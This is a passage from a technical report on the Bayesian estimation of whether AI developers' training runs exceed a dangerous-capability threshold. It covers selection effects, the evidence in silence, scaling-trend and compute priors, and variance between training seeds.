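Here f is the bell curve for one developer's departure from the shared level, with a standard deviation of √17 months, and F is the probability that another developer's departure is smaller than the first's. The ordinary calculation leaves out the last factor, which gives more weight to low values of L because a high shared level would probably have produced a higher best score.

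If A's score of +1 is the better of two, the chance for an untested developer is 26% instead of 33%. If it is the best of five, the chance is 17%, about the same as before any test. If A's score is +7 and is the best of five, the chance is 48% instead of 57%.

The claim that full information makes a correction unnecessary has been controversial. In 1994 Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian posterior already takes all of the data into account, so it can't matter whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or picked it because it looked extreme. Most statisticians would expect the best of ten results to need some discount. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the conflict with ten drug compounds. Senn's prior for each compound's true effect was an independent bell curve with known mean and width. Senn picked a compound at random in 500 simulated experiments,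 and the one with the highest observed effect in another 500. In both groups the true effect was on average about a fifth of the observed one. A given observed effect therefore justified the same estimate whether or not it was the highest of the ten.

Senn explains that the prior contains far more information than it appears to. Knowing the exact distribution of true effects is like having already seen thousands of compounds, so nine more add nothing. Dawid himself had criticised standard priors for an "unreasonable determinism". Senn then gave the compounds an unknown average effect in common, much like the shared level. The other nine results now help to estimate that average, and in new simulations winners no longer had the same expected true effect as randomly chosen compounds with the same observed effect.

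Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, distinguish between an analyst who has all ten results and one who has only the highest. The first learns nothing from being told which result is the highest, so Dawid's statement holds, but the second learns that the other nine were lower. Lu and Deng derive an exact formula for the difference this makes. In a version of Senn's example, an observed effect of 3.25 justifies an estimate of 0.65 if it comes from a compound chosen in advance, and 0.40 if it is the highest of ten. The difference disappears for very extreme scores, which would probably be the highest anyway.

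For training runs, then, selection affects the estimate for B because the shared level is uncertain. If observers knew that level exactly, neither the number of developers tested nor A's score would change the estimate.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) gives another way to tell when a correction is necessary. A pupil's test score equals their true ability plus an error. Abilities average 0, and both ability and error have a standard deviation of 1. A college admits everyone who scores above 0, and a professor sees an admitted student with a score of 1. The best estimate of that student's ability is 0.5, the same as without selection. But suppose the ability stays fixed and only scores above 0 reach the estimator, as if the pupil retook the test until they scored above 0. The best estimate after a score of 1 is then only 0.10. According to *Bayesian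 Selective Inference* (2020), Yekutieli's view is that Dawid had implicitly assumed the professor's situation.

The shared level stays the same while one developer after another measures a model, so each measurement is another test of that level. The public hears only about a high score.

A single company can produce the same effect by testing one model many times. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, notes that if someone splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups and reports the best group, even a Bayesian with the standard prior has to correct for the selection. If A tried ten prompting methods with independent errors of 2 months each and published the highest score, that score would be about 3.1 months too high on average. Prompting methods can also draw out real ability, so a tester can't treat the whole gain as error. In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid warned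 that this kind of selection can make the conclusion enormously more sensitive to the prior.

### What silence is worth

Suppose B has a finished model and has published nothing since A's narrow crossing. Before considering the silence, an observer gives B's run a 33% chance of being above the threshold. How the silence should change that estimate depends on whether B has tested the model and which results it would have published.

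B's test has the same error as A's. A model above the threshold has an 84% chance of scoring above it, and a model below has a 10% chance. Suppose we know that B has run the test, and that it announces half of its crossings and no negative results. B then stays silent 58% of the time if its model is above the threshold and 95% of the time if it is below. The likelihood ratio for silence is 58/95, or 0.61, which lowers the chance that B's model is above the threshold to 23%.

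| B's behaviour | Chance that B's run is above, given silence |
|---|---|
| Has tested, announces every crossing | 8% |
| Has tested, announces half of its crossings | 23% |
| May have tested (50%), announces half of its crossings | 28% |
| Never publishes any result | 33% |
| Has tested, hides crossings, publishes half of its negative results | 45% |

In the last row, silence is evidence of a crossing, because a company that prefers to publish reassuring results and hasn't published one has probably had fewer to publish. If it always published negative results and never published crossings, silence would be equivalent to announcing a crossing, and the chance would be 80%.

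Companies have reasons to behave as the lower rows describe, since declaring a crossing can harm them. Silence from B soon after A's announcement is even weaker evidence, because B may not have finished testing. An observer who can't tell which row applies should keep their estimate fairly close to 33%.

Silence from companies that have tested their models also affects the estimate for a company that hasn't. Suppose four developers besides A have comparable models. If none of the four has run the test, a sixth, untested developer's run has a 33% chance of being above the threshold. If all four have run it and would certainly have announced a crossing, their silence means they all scored below the threshold, and the sixth developer's chance is 15%. The public record is identical in both cases. Without releasing any scores, an auditor could distinguish the two cases by confirming that the four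 tests took place and that the companies had committed to announcing any crossing.

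## Prior expectations from scaling trends

The observer in the running example expected developer B's run to fall 5 months short of the threshold, with a standard deviation of 4 months for the shared level. For a real run, both numbers usually come from a trend. The observer fits a line to earlier models' scores, reads off the value for the run's date and compute, and adjusts it for what they know about the developer. The scatter around the line gives a first estimate of how wrong that value could be.

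The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is convenient for tracking progress. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Suppose B finished its model in mid-November 2026 and the dangerous ability appears at about 170 points. Epoch AI's trend for the best models stood at 168 on 12 November. If B's models usually score 4 points below that trend, the new one should score about 164, which is 6 points, or 5 months of progress, below the threshold. The adjustment for the developer can matter more than the trend. Models that Alibaba, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek released in August 2026 scored 8 to 9 points below the trend, so an observer who used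 the trend as the prior for one of those companies would overestimate its progress by 7 or 8 months.

The 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to the trend line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record is much wider than this scatter implies, because it also allows for errors in the scores and the slope. For 12 November, the interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 months.

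That interval used data as of 1 September, so the autumn's models were a fair test of it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The record is 174, according to Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch AI's data. After only ten weeks, the record was about 5 months ahead of the trend and barely inside the interval.

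Even a perfect forecast of the index would leave some uncertainty about the index value at which the dangerous ability appears. If the trend contributes at most 2.5 months to an s of 4 months, uncertainty about that value must contribute at least 3.1 months, because the squares of the two contributions add up to the square of s. Tests of the dangerous ability itself would reduce this uncertainty, but more benchmark data wouldn't reduce it much.

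### Time horizons

The other widely used trend is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR measures mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

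The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates the length of a task from the average time of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals more than 4 months of progress. The same human times apply to every model, so an error in them should be counted in s, even though it looks like measurement error.

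The gap between benchmarks and real work may be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI handles reliably inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. That is a gap of about five doublings, or 18 months. These figures come from research work at AI companies, so they don't transfer directly to cyberattacks or biology projects. But they suggest that if the threshold concerns real-world harm, a prior based on benchmarks could overestimate all developers' capabilities at once, by more than a year of progress.

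### How trend forecasts have fared

Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year. Extending that line to June 2026 gives about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a gap of 16 months of progress at the current rate. The break was hard to see when it happened. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, was inside the 90% interval around the old line, and only o1, three months later, was above that interval. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar break in some other measures.

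Forecasts of a dangerous ability have been off by about as much. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

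By a rough calculation, models reached eight hours about 16 months earlier than even the faster trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings, which would take until around the end of 2028 at 8 months per doubling and until August 2027 at 4.7 months. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks is a very small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, so the true miss could be a good deal smaller, though it would still be large compared with an s of 4 months.

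To check whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model, AISI had left out each model in turn and found doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An observer who took that range as the whole uncertainty would have expected a model to reach the eight-hour mark between June and October 2027. The check shows that the fit to past models was stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in its test set takes 12 hours, so the set can't show how far ahead of the old trend they are.

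Individual forecasters have had mixed results. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate of the doubling time is still 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks of that forecast, the best measured horizon jumped from 5 hours to about 12, and the forecast looked much too low. Yet the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report for November is close to the median. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is loose, but abandoning a trend after one surprising model can also be a mistake.

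That forecaster's range also roughly shows how uncertain an informed person was about the best models a year ahead. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 months of progress at the latest doubling time, or about 5 months if horizons double every six months. The assumed s of 4 months is between the two, although it also has to cover uncertainty about the threshold.

Forecasts of harder thresholds move further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the best human team without AI. The member of the group who expected this soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November 2026, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but anyone using the previous forecast as a prior would have had to move it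 by more than a year in a single revision.

### What the misses imply for s

A trend gives a good estimate of the shared level shortly after someone has measured the ability, and a worse one as time passes, because any error in the growth rate accumulates. A simple way to include this is

s² = (scatter)² + (rate error × months since the last good measurement)² + (error in placing the threshold)²

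Rate error is the fraction by which actual progress might differ from the trend. The table uses illustrative values of 1 month for scatter, 30% for rate error and 3 months for threshold error. B's expected level is again 5 months short of the threshold, and A scores 1 month above it. The other quantities are the same as in the original example.

| Months since the last good measurement | s | Update fraction | B before | B after |
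|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 16% | 30% |
| 12 | 4.8 | 0.57 | 20% | 37% |
| 24 | 7.9 | 0.78 | 28% | 48% |

Allowing for a 30% error in the growth rate isn't especially cautious. AISI's estimate of the rate rose by 70% between November and February, and METR's latest estimate is almost twice its original one. Even the size of a past speed-up can be hard to estimate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while its current analysis finds that the rate of progress more than doubled in September 2024.

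In most of these misses, models were ahead of the trend. An observer should therefore raise the expected level somewhat as well as widen s. Widening s alone would make a slowdown as likely as another acceleration, which the recent record doesn't support.

Some of the surprise may instead be specific to individual developers. The two models that beat the cyber trend came from two companies, which suggests that the surprise was shared. But Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes most of the acceleration. Six months at double speed would put a company 6 months ahead of its old trend, with a plausible range of about 2 to 12 months. The extra uncertainty goes into s if the company's competitors have sped up equally, which makes a crossing more informative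 about them, and into d if they haven't, which makes it less informative.

### Priors based on compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach from a training run's compute, whereas a trend over time uses only the run's date. It uses about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones, for models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models with a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives a score of 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard mathematics.

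To test whether such a curve holds for later models, they divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and applied it to the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, too many newer models scored above it. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single cut-off that ignored compute.

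If the threshold were exactly on the curve, a model drawn at random from this collection would have about a 2% chance of exceeding it. That would be a bad prior for B, because the collection consists mostly of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and many are different people's modifications of the same base model. A leading developer's release should be much nearer the top. The curve is therefore better read as a rough estimate of what such a developer's run will reach than as an upper limit.

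The mathematics result shows how quickly these priors can become outdated. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 98% level on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Compute wasn't constant, and part of both rises may come from training small models on more data. Still, if a dangerous ability depends mainly on reasoning, as hacking may, an observer should refit the curve often. Zhang and colleagues find that about 20% of the full testing budget recovers almost the same curve.

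Their curve doesn't distinguish between developers. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, include a term for each model family, meaning models with similar designs and training data:

ability = family effect + effect of model size and amount of training data

This is close to the report's probability model, with the second term corresponding to the shared level and the family effect to the developer effect. They fit their model to 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, using four separate abilities. They then withheld larger models, such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and predicted their scores. Nearly all the actual scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for two reasoning benchmarks. Their width came mainly from variation that the statistical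 model can't explain, which more data of the same kind wouldn't remove.

The withheld models all had smaller siblings in the data, so the family effect was already partly known. The test was therefore like predicting A's next run from A's earlier ones. The intervals would have to be wider for a developer with no earlier scores. The equation also has no term for date, and the test doesn't establish how well the equation would predict next year's models.

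Mathematical ability depended more on the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more on model size. Two runs with equal compute can therefore have different expected levels of the same dangerous ability, depending on how each developer divided compute between model size and data, though neither study measured a dangerous ability.

### When developers don't disclose compute or methods

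These methods need inputs that companies rarely publish. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to assess the risks of their models before and during training, where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could disclose in advance, including the run's dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, and whether the company expects the model to approach a risk threshold. An observer with this information could build a fairly good prior for an untested run and check whether the disclosures are consistent with each other.

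Companies already have this information, as Belfield points out, but may consider it commercially sensitive because it would help competitors guess their release dates, costs and performance. Belfield suggests they could give governments whatever they can't publish. A government might then have a much narrower prior than an outsider. Even Zhang and colleagues could fit their closed-model curve only to models whose compute was known.

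If an outsider doesn't know the size of B's run, and this adds 3 months of uncertainty to B's expected level, B's chance of being above the threshold in the original example rises slightly, from 18% to 21% before A's crossing and from 33% to 35% after it. If A doesn't disclose its compute either, A may have crossed only because its run was unusually large. The update fraction then falls from 0.48 to 0.38, and B's chance after the crossing is 32%. Knowing the size of A's run as well as B's therefore helps an outsider learn about B from A's result.

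### When the prior is already close to certainty

Some thresholds are far below the current trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. If a dangerous ability appears at about that level, a company whose models score 6 points below the best would have passed it about 10 months before November 2026. Before anyone tests A's model, B's run would then have a 97% chance of being above the threshold, using the original standard deviations.

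The observer also gives A's model a 96% chance of crossing, so learning that it has crossed raises B's chance by less than one percentage point. If A's model failed to cross, B's chance would fall to 80%. For thresholds like this, almost all the evidence that B's run is dangerous comes from the trend, and the observer gains very little by waiting for another company's model to cross.

If the expected level is instead 10 months short of the threshold, the chance that B's run is above it starts at 3% and rises to about 20% after a report that A has crossed.

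## What repeated training runs show about chance variation

Trend forecasts help an observer set s, but reveal little about r, the standard deviation of the run effect. To measure r, someone has to train the same model more than once.

Training involves chance in at least two ways, because the model's internal numbers start at random values and the program shuffles the training data into a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If a developer changes only the seed, the second run has the same recipe, data and compute as the first, so the shared level and the developer effect are also the same. Any difference in true capability between the two runs is therefore due to chance. One company's successive models usually differ in recipe too, so the spread between seeds is best treated as a minimum for r.

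*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, separates the spread between seeds from two other kinds of variation that are easy to measure by mistake. One is the fluctuation between checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during a single run. The other is the noise from testing on a limited number of questions, which is part of m.

### Repeating the whole of pretraining

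Several groups have repeated pretraining, the first large stage of training, from start to finish. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used models with 7 billion. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used models of sizes in between. The table gives spreads in percentage points of accuracy.

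| Study | Parameters | Runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 at each of 5 sizes | Scores generally consistent, with 2 outliers among the 50 runs |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 sets of training data | Standard deviation of up to 2 points |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | Repeated with different seeds | Swings of 2 to 4 points |
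| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* | 3 billion | 3 | Average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5; a range of 1.6 points on grammar |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Standard deviation of 0.1 points on everyday reasoning, 0.9 on school science and 1.8 on programming |

Most of these spreads are small. If the best models take two years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, they gain about 3 points a month, and a standard deviation of 1 or 2 points equals 0.3 to 0.6 months of progress. The running example assumes an r of 2 months.

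The programming result is less reassuring than it looks, because the standard deviation of 1.8 points is about a seventh of the average score, which was only 12%. Madaan and colleagues point out that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin of error from the limited number of questions, but that margin is about two standard errors. The spread is larger than one standard error on five of their 14 tests, so r can be as large as the part of m that comes from the choice of questions.

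Their ten runs all used the same data order, but changing it too would probably have added little variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the prediction error of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. There were only five runs of each kind, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread.

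Models with similar average scores can also have different abilities. When van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models that differed only in seed, agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs can therefore get about the same number of questions right while getting different ones right. A dangerous-capability test measures one ability, so r could be larger for that ability than for an average over many.

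All these estimates are rough because they come from few runs. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured from ten runs, or from 0.5 to 6.3 times the one measured from three.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for a way to measure chance variation without repeated training runs. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. On benchmarks where these models' scores varied more, scores also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can measure this checkpoint variation without a second run, and Heineman and colleagues had the checkpoints to do so for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but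 it doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equal in size. If a model trained from one seed learns an ability and a model trained from another never does, the last checkpoints of either run won't reveal the difference.

### Repeating the later training

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) credit this stage with many of today's most important abilities, and report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1. Chance variation at this stage could therefore affect a dangerous ability more than chance variation in pretraining.

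Measurements of how much training runs vary by chance disagree. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, using three seeds per setting, and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion. *What Broke & Why* calculates that confirming a 5-point gain would take 16 seeds per method, and confirming a 2-point gain would take about a hundred. Under the usual conventions for such calculations, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used a different kind of later training, found that training variation was roughly twice the error bar people usually quote.

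Khatri and colleagues provide some evidence that a good training recipe can be predictable. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This suggests that a stable run tends to continue its early trend, but one run can't show what trend another seed would have produced.

### When runs split into successes and failures

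The standard deviation is a poor summary if some runs learn an ability and others don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this by training hundreds of very small models at each size. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each size and made the models larger by either adding layers or widening them.

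The smallest models all failed. When the models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the components that look back at earlier text), a group of successful runs suddenly appeared alongside the failures. Beyond that size, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually. The most common score stayed low for longer, then jumped when it switched from the failing group to the successful one. Someone who trained one model per size could easily see a jump and conclude that the ability requires the larger size, even though some smaller models already had it. With other random seeds, the same experiment showed smooth improvement.

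Strict scoring can create an artificial split, since an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error, and the two groups remained. In a separate task, with 250 seeds per size, models counted from one number to another. The successful runs kept getting better as the layers got wider, but the chance of success first fell and then rose, so a larger run isn't always more likely to have an ability.

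Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

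When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or more. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10% MMLU data, and its runs split into two groups at much lower proportions.

Guessing scores 25% on this test, so "success" mostly meant learning to answer in the required format. The original models could already do that, and the experiment measured whether they relearned it. The experiment is good evidence that chance can determine whether a run acquires a simple skill, but much weaker evidence about a skill as complicated as planning a cyberattack.

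Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behaviour in ordinary pretraining, using ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. The main task was to continue a repeated string of text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. If an observer starts with no view of the success rate, ten successes in ten runs still leave a 5% chance that the true rate is below 76%.

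Chance also affected when a model learned the task. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, at a different point for each seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model looks at, from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint had mainly lacked the right patterns. A model that fails a test partway through training may therefore just have a seed that learns the task later.

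### What one success implies about the success rate

Suppose a fraction p of training runs at a certain scale produce a model with a dangerous ability, and p is the same for developers A and B. If A's model crosses the threshold and the test was right, this proves that a run at that scale can produce such a model. It is weaker evidence about the size of p.

If the observer thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected success rate is 1/2. After one success, each value of p gets weight in proportion to p, and the expected rate becomes

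E[p²] / E[p] = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

B's chance therefore rises from 50% to 67%. The observer still knows little about p, which has a 90% chance of being between 22% and 97% and a 25% chance of being below 50%.

The size of the update depends on what the observer believed about p, even if the expected rate was 50% in every case:

| Belief about p before the crossing | B's chance before | B's chance after |
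|---|---|---|
| Probably close to 0 or close to 1 (beta distribution with both parameters 0.1) | 50% | 92% |
| Any value equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| Probably close to one half (beta distribution with both parameters 10) | 50% | 52% |
| Known to be exactly one half | 50% | 50% |

The top row describes an ability that, at a given scale, either nearly all runs have or nearly all runs lack, so A's result removes most of the uncertainty about B. In the bottom row, the observer already knows how much depends on luck, and A succeeded by luck. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the top row fits scales well below or well above the one where an ability appears, and that the lower rows fit scales near it.

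The calculation also assumes A trained only one model. If A trained five and the public learns only that at least one succeeded, B's chance rises to 57% instead of 67%. Developers abandon runs that go badly, so an outsider may not know how many attempts came before the announced one.

### Why r could be smaller or larger at the frontier

None of these experiments repeats a run at the scale of the leading models. Experiments on small models probably overestimate r for well-established abilities. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* the larger model varied less, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that larger models with different seeds become more alike late in training, while the smallest never do. But the models' predictions for rare words ended up less alike than before training. If the knowledge behind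 a dangerous ability is rare in the training data, r for that ability may be larger than these averages suggest.

Size may also matter less than how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. A leading model that can barely carry out a long cyberattack may vary between runs much as a tiny model that can barely add long numbers does. Zhao and colleagues found a case where adding layers made runs less alike. On a grammar task, their three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, with a few reaching 100%. Their six-layer models mostly scored 100%, but some scored 0%, because each model learned one of two rules that fitted the training examples.

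Simple tasks could bias r in either direction. Researchers often choose such tasks because each depends on a single trick, which makes an all-or-nothing result more likely than for an ability that a model can learn in several ways. But a real attack needs many skills at once. If it needs three, and each appears independently in 90% of runs, only 73% of runs have all three.

Close supervision should make r smaller at the frontier. Both outliers in *PolyPythias* had sudden spikes in training error, which a company spending heavily on a run would probably notice and correct. But it might not notice a missing skill. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the distribution of error on ordinary training text across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, even though performance on the skill split into groups. The fixed recipe biases the estimate of r downwards, since two real runs rarely differ only in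 their seeds.

For a broad ability that models acquire gradually, an r of 1 month or less seems reasonable. For a new ability near the scale where it first appears, an r of 2 months may be too low, and a two-group distribution would be more realistic than a bell curve.

In the running example, B's final probability hardly depends on the value of r. A's narrow crossing raises B's chance of being above the threshold from 16% to 34% if r is 0.5 months, and from 24% to 32% if r is 5 months. The chance that A's own next run is above the threshold depends more on r, because a crossing that owes more to luck is less likely to repeat. After the crossing, that chance is 53% if r is 0.5 months and 36% if r is 5 months.

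## How far developers' models differ and how closely they move together

To estimate d, the standard deviation of the developer effect, we have to compare models from different developers, because repeated runs of one recipe all come from the same developer. The running example assumes that d is 3 months.

Developer B's expected capability already includes any known lag, so B's d measures only how far its next model might deviate from its usual position.

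A and B can also have different values of d. A's value is in the denominator of the update fraction, so the less predictable A is, the less we can infer from its result about other developers. A larger value for B only widens the range of capabilities that B's run might have.

### Differences at equal compute

The regression by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to measuring d directly, because it compares developers at equal compute:

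log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is a model's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, corrected for guessing, and its log-odds is ln(score/(1 − score)). Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The period effect covers progress that all developers shared between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten major developers and three groups of smaller ones each have their own constant effect.

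Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and the developer explains 14%. Another 47% is specific to the individual model. When the sample includes only major developers, compute's share rises to 45%, and the developer's share reaches 34% in some samples. These shares depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Compute would explain none of the variation among rivals with equal compute, but it was bound to explain a lot here because models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th.

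The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best models from the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each model's predicted score into components. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's predicted score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. But GPT-4.5 came out 19 months later and used almost 5,000 times as much compute. Two rivals that finish runs with similar compute in the same month differ only in the other components, however small those are next to the effect of a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

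To convert d to months, we need to know how much the log-odds rise in a month of progress. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 have scores 2.5 apart in log-odds. The two models are 24 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 21 months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. A month of progress therefore raises the log-odds by about 0.12. This conversion is rough because it relies on two models and one benchmark.

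| Models compared | Standard deviation in log-odds | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Models by the same developer | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Ten major developers, models of all sizes | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Nine major developers, larger models only | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The top row is based on the finding that models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after controlling for compute, period and developer. A 41-fold gap is 1.61 factors of ten, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.63 of a factor of ten. Each factor of ten corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds.

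Because the regression has removed the developer effects, this gap reflects r and m, not d. It is much larger than the month or less that changing the random seed usually produces, so most of it must come from developers' deliberate choices. A model specialised for one kind of task will score poorly for its compute on a general test, even if training went perfectly. Errors in compute estimates also look like differences in efficiency. A company training its largest general-purpose model has usually tried the recipe at smaller scales and wants broad ability, so 4 months probably overstates the spread among frontier models.

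The lower rows use the estimated developer effects, which shrink when small models are left out. Across all sizes, Microsoft's models appear to use compute about 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek's. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the advantage is only about 1.3-fold. Mertens and colleagues likewise conclude that a company's "secret sauce" does more for small, cheap models than for the frontier. The third row leaves out Nvidia, whose larger models were more than 16 months behind the other nine companies' at equal compute. Given that outlier, a bell curve may not suit the whole industry.

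The bottom row would suggest a d of about 1 month for the leading closed developers, but the estimates behind it are very imprecise. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the full sample are each about 0.7 in log-odds, or more than 5 months. Some of that error probably shifts all three estimates together, since they all depend on how the equation extrapolates to very large runs. The companies also don't publish their compute, so the study relies on outside estimates for many of their models.

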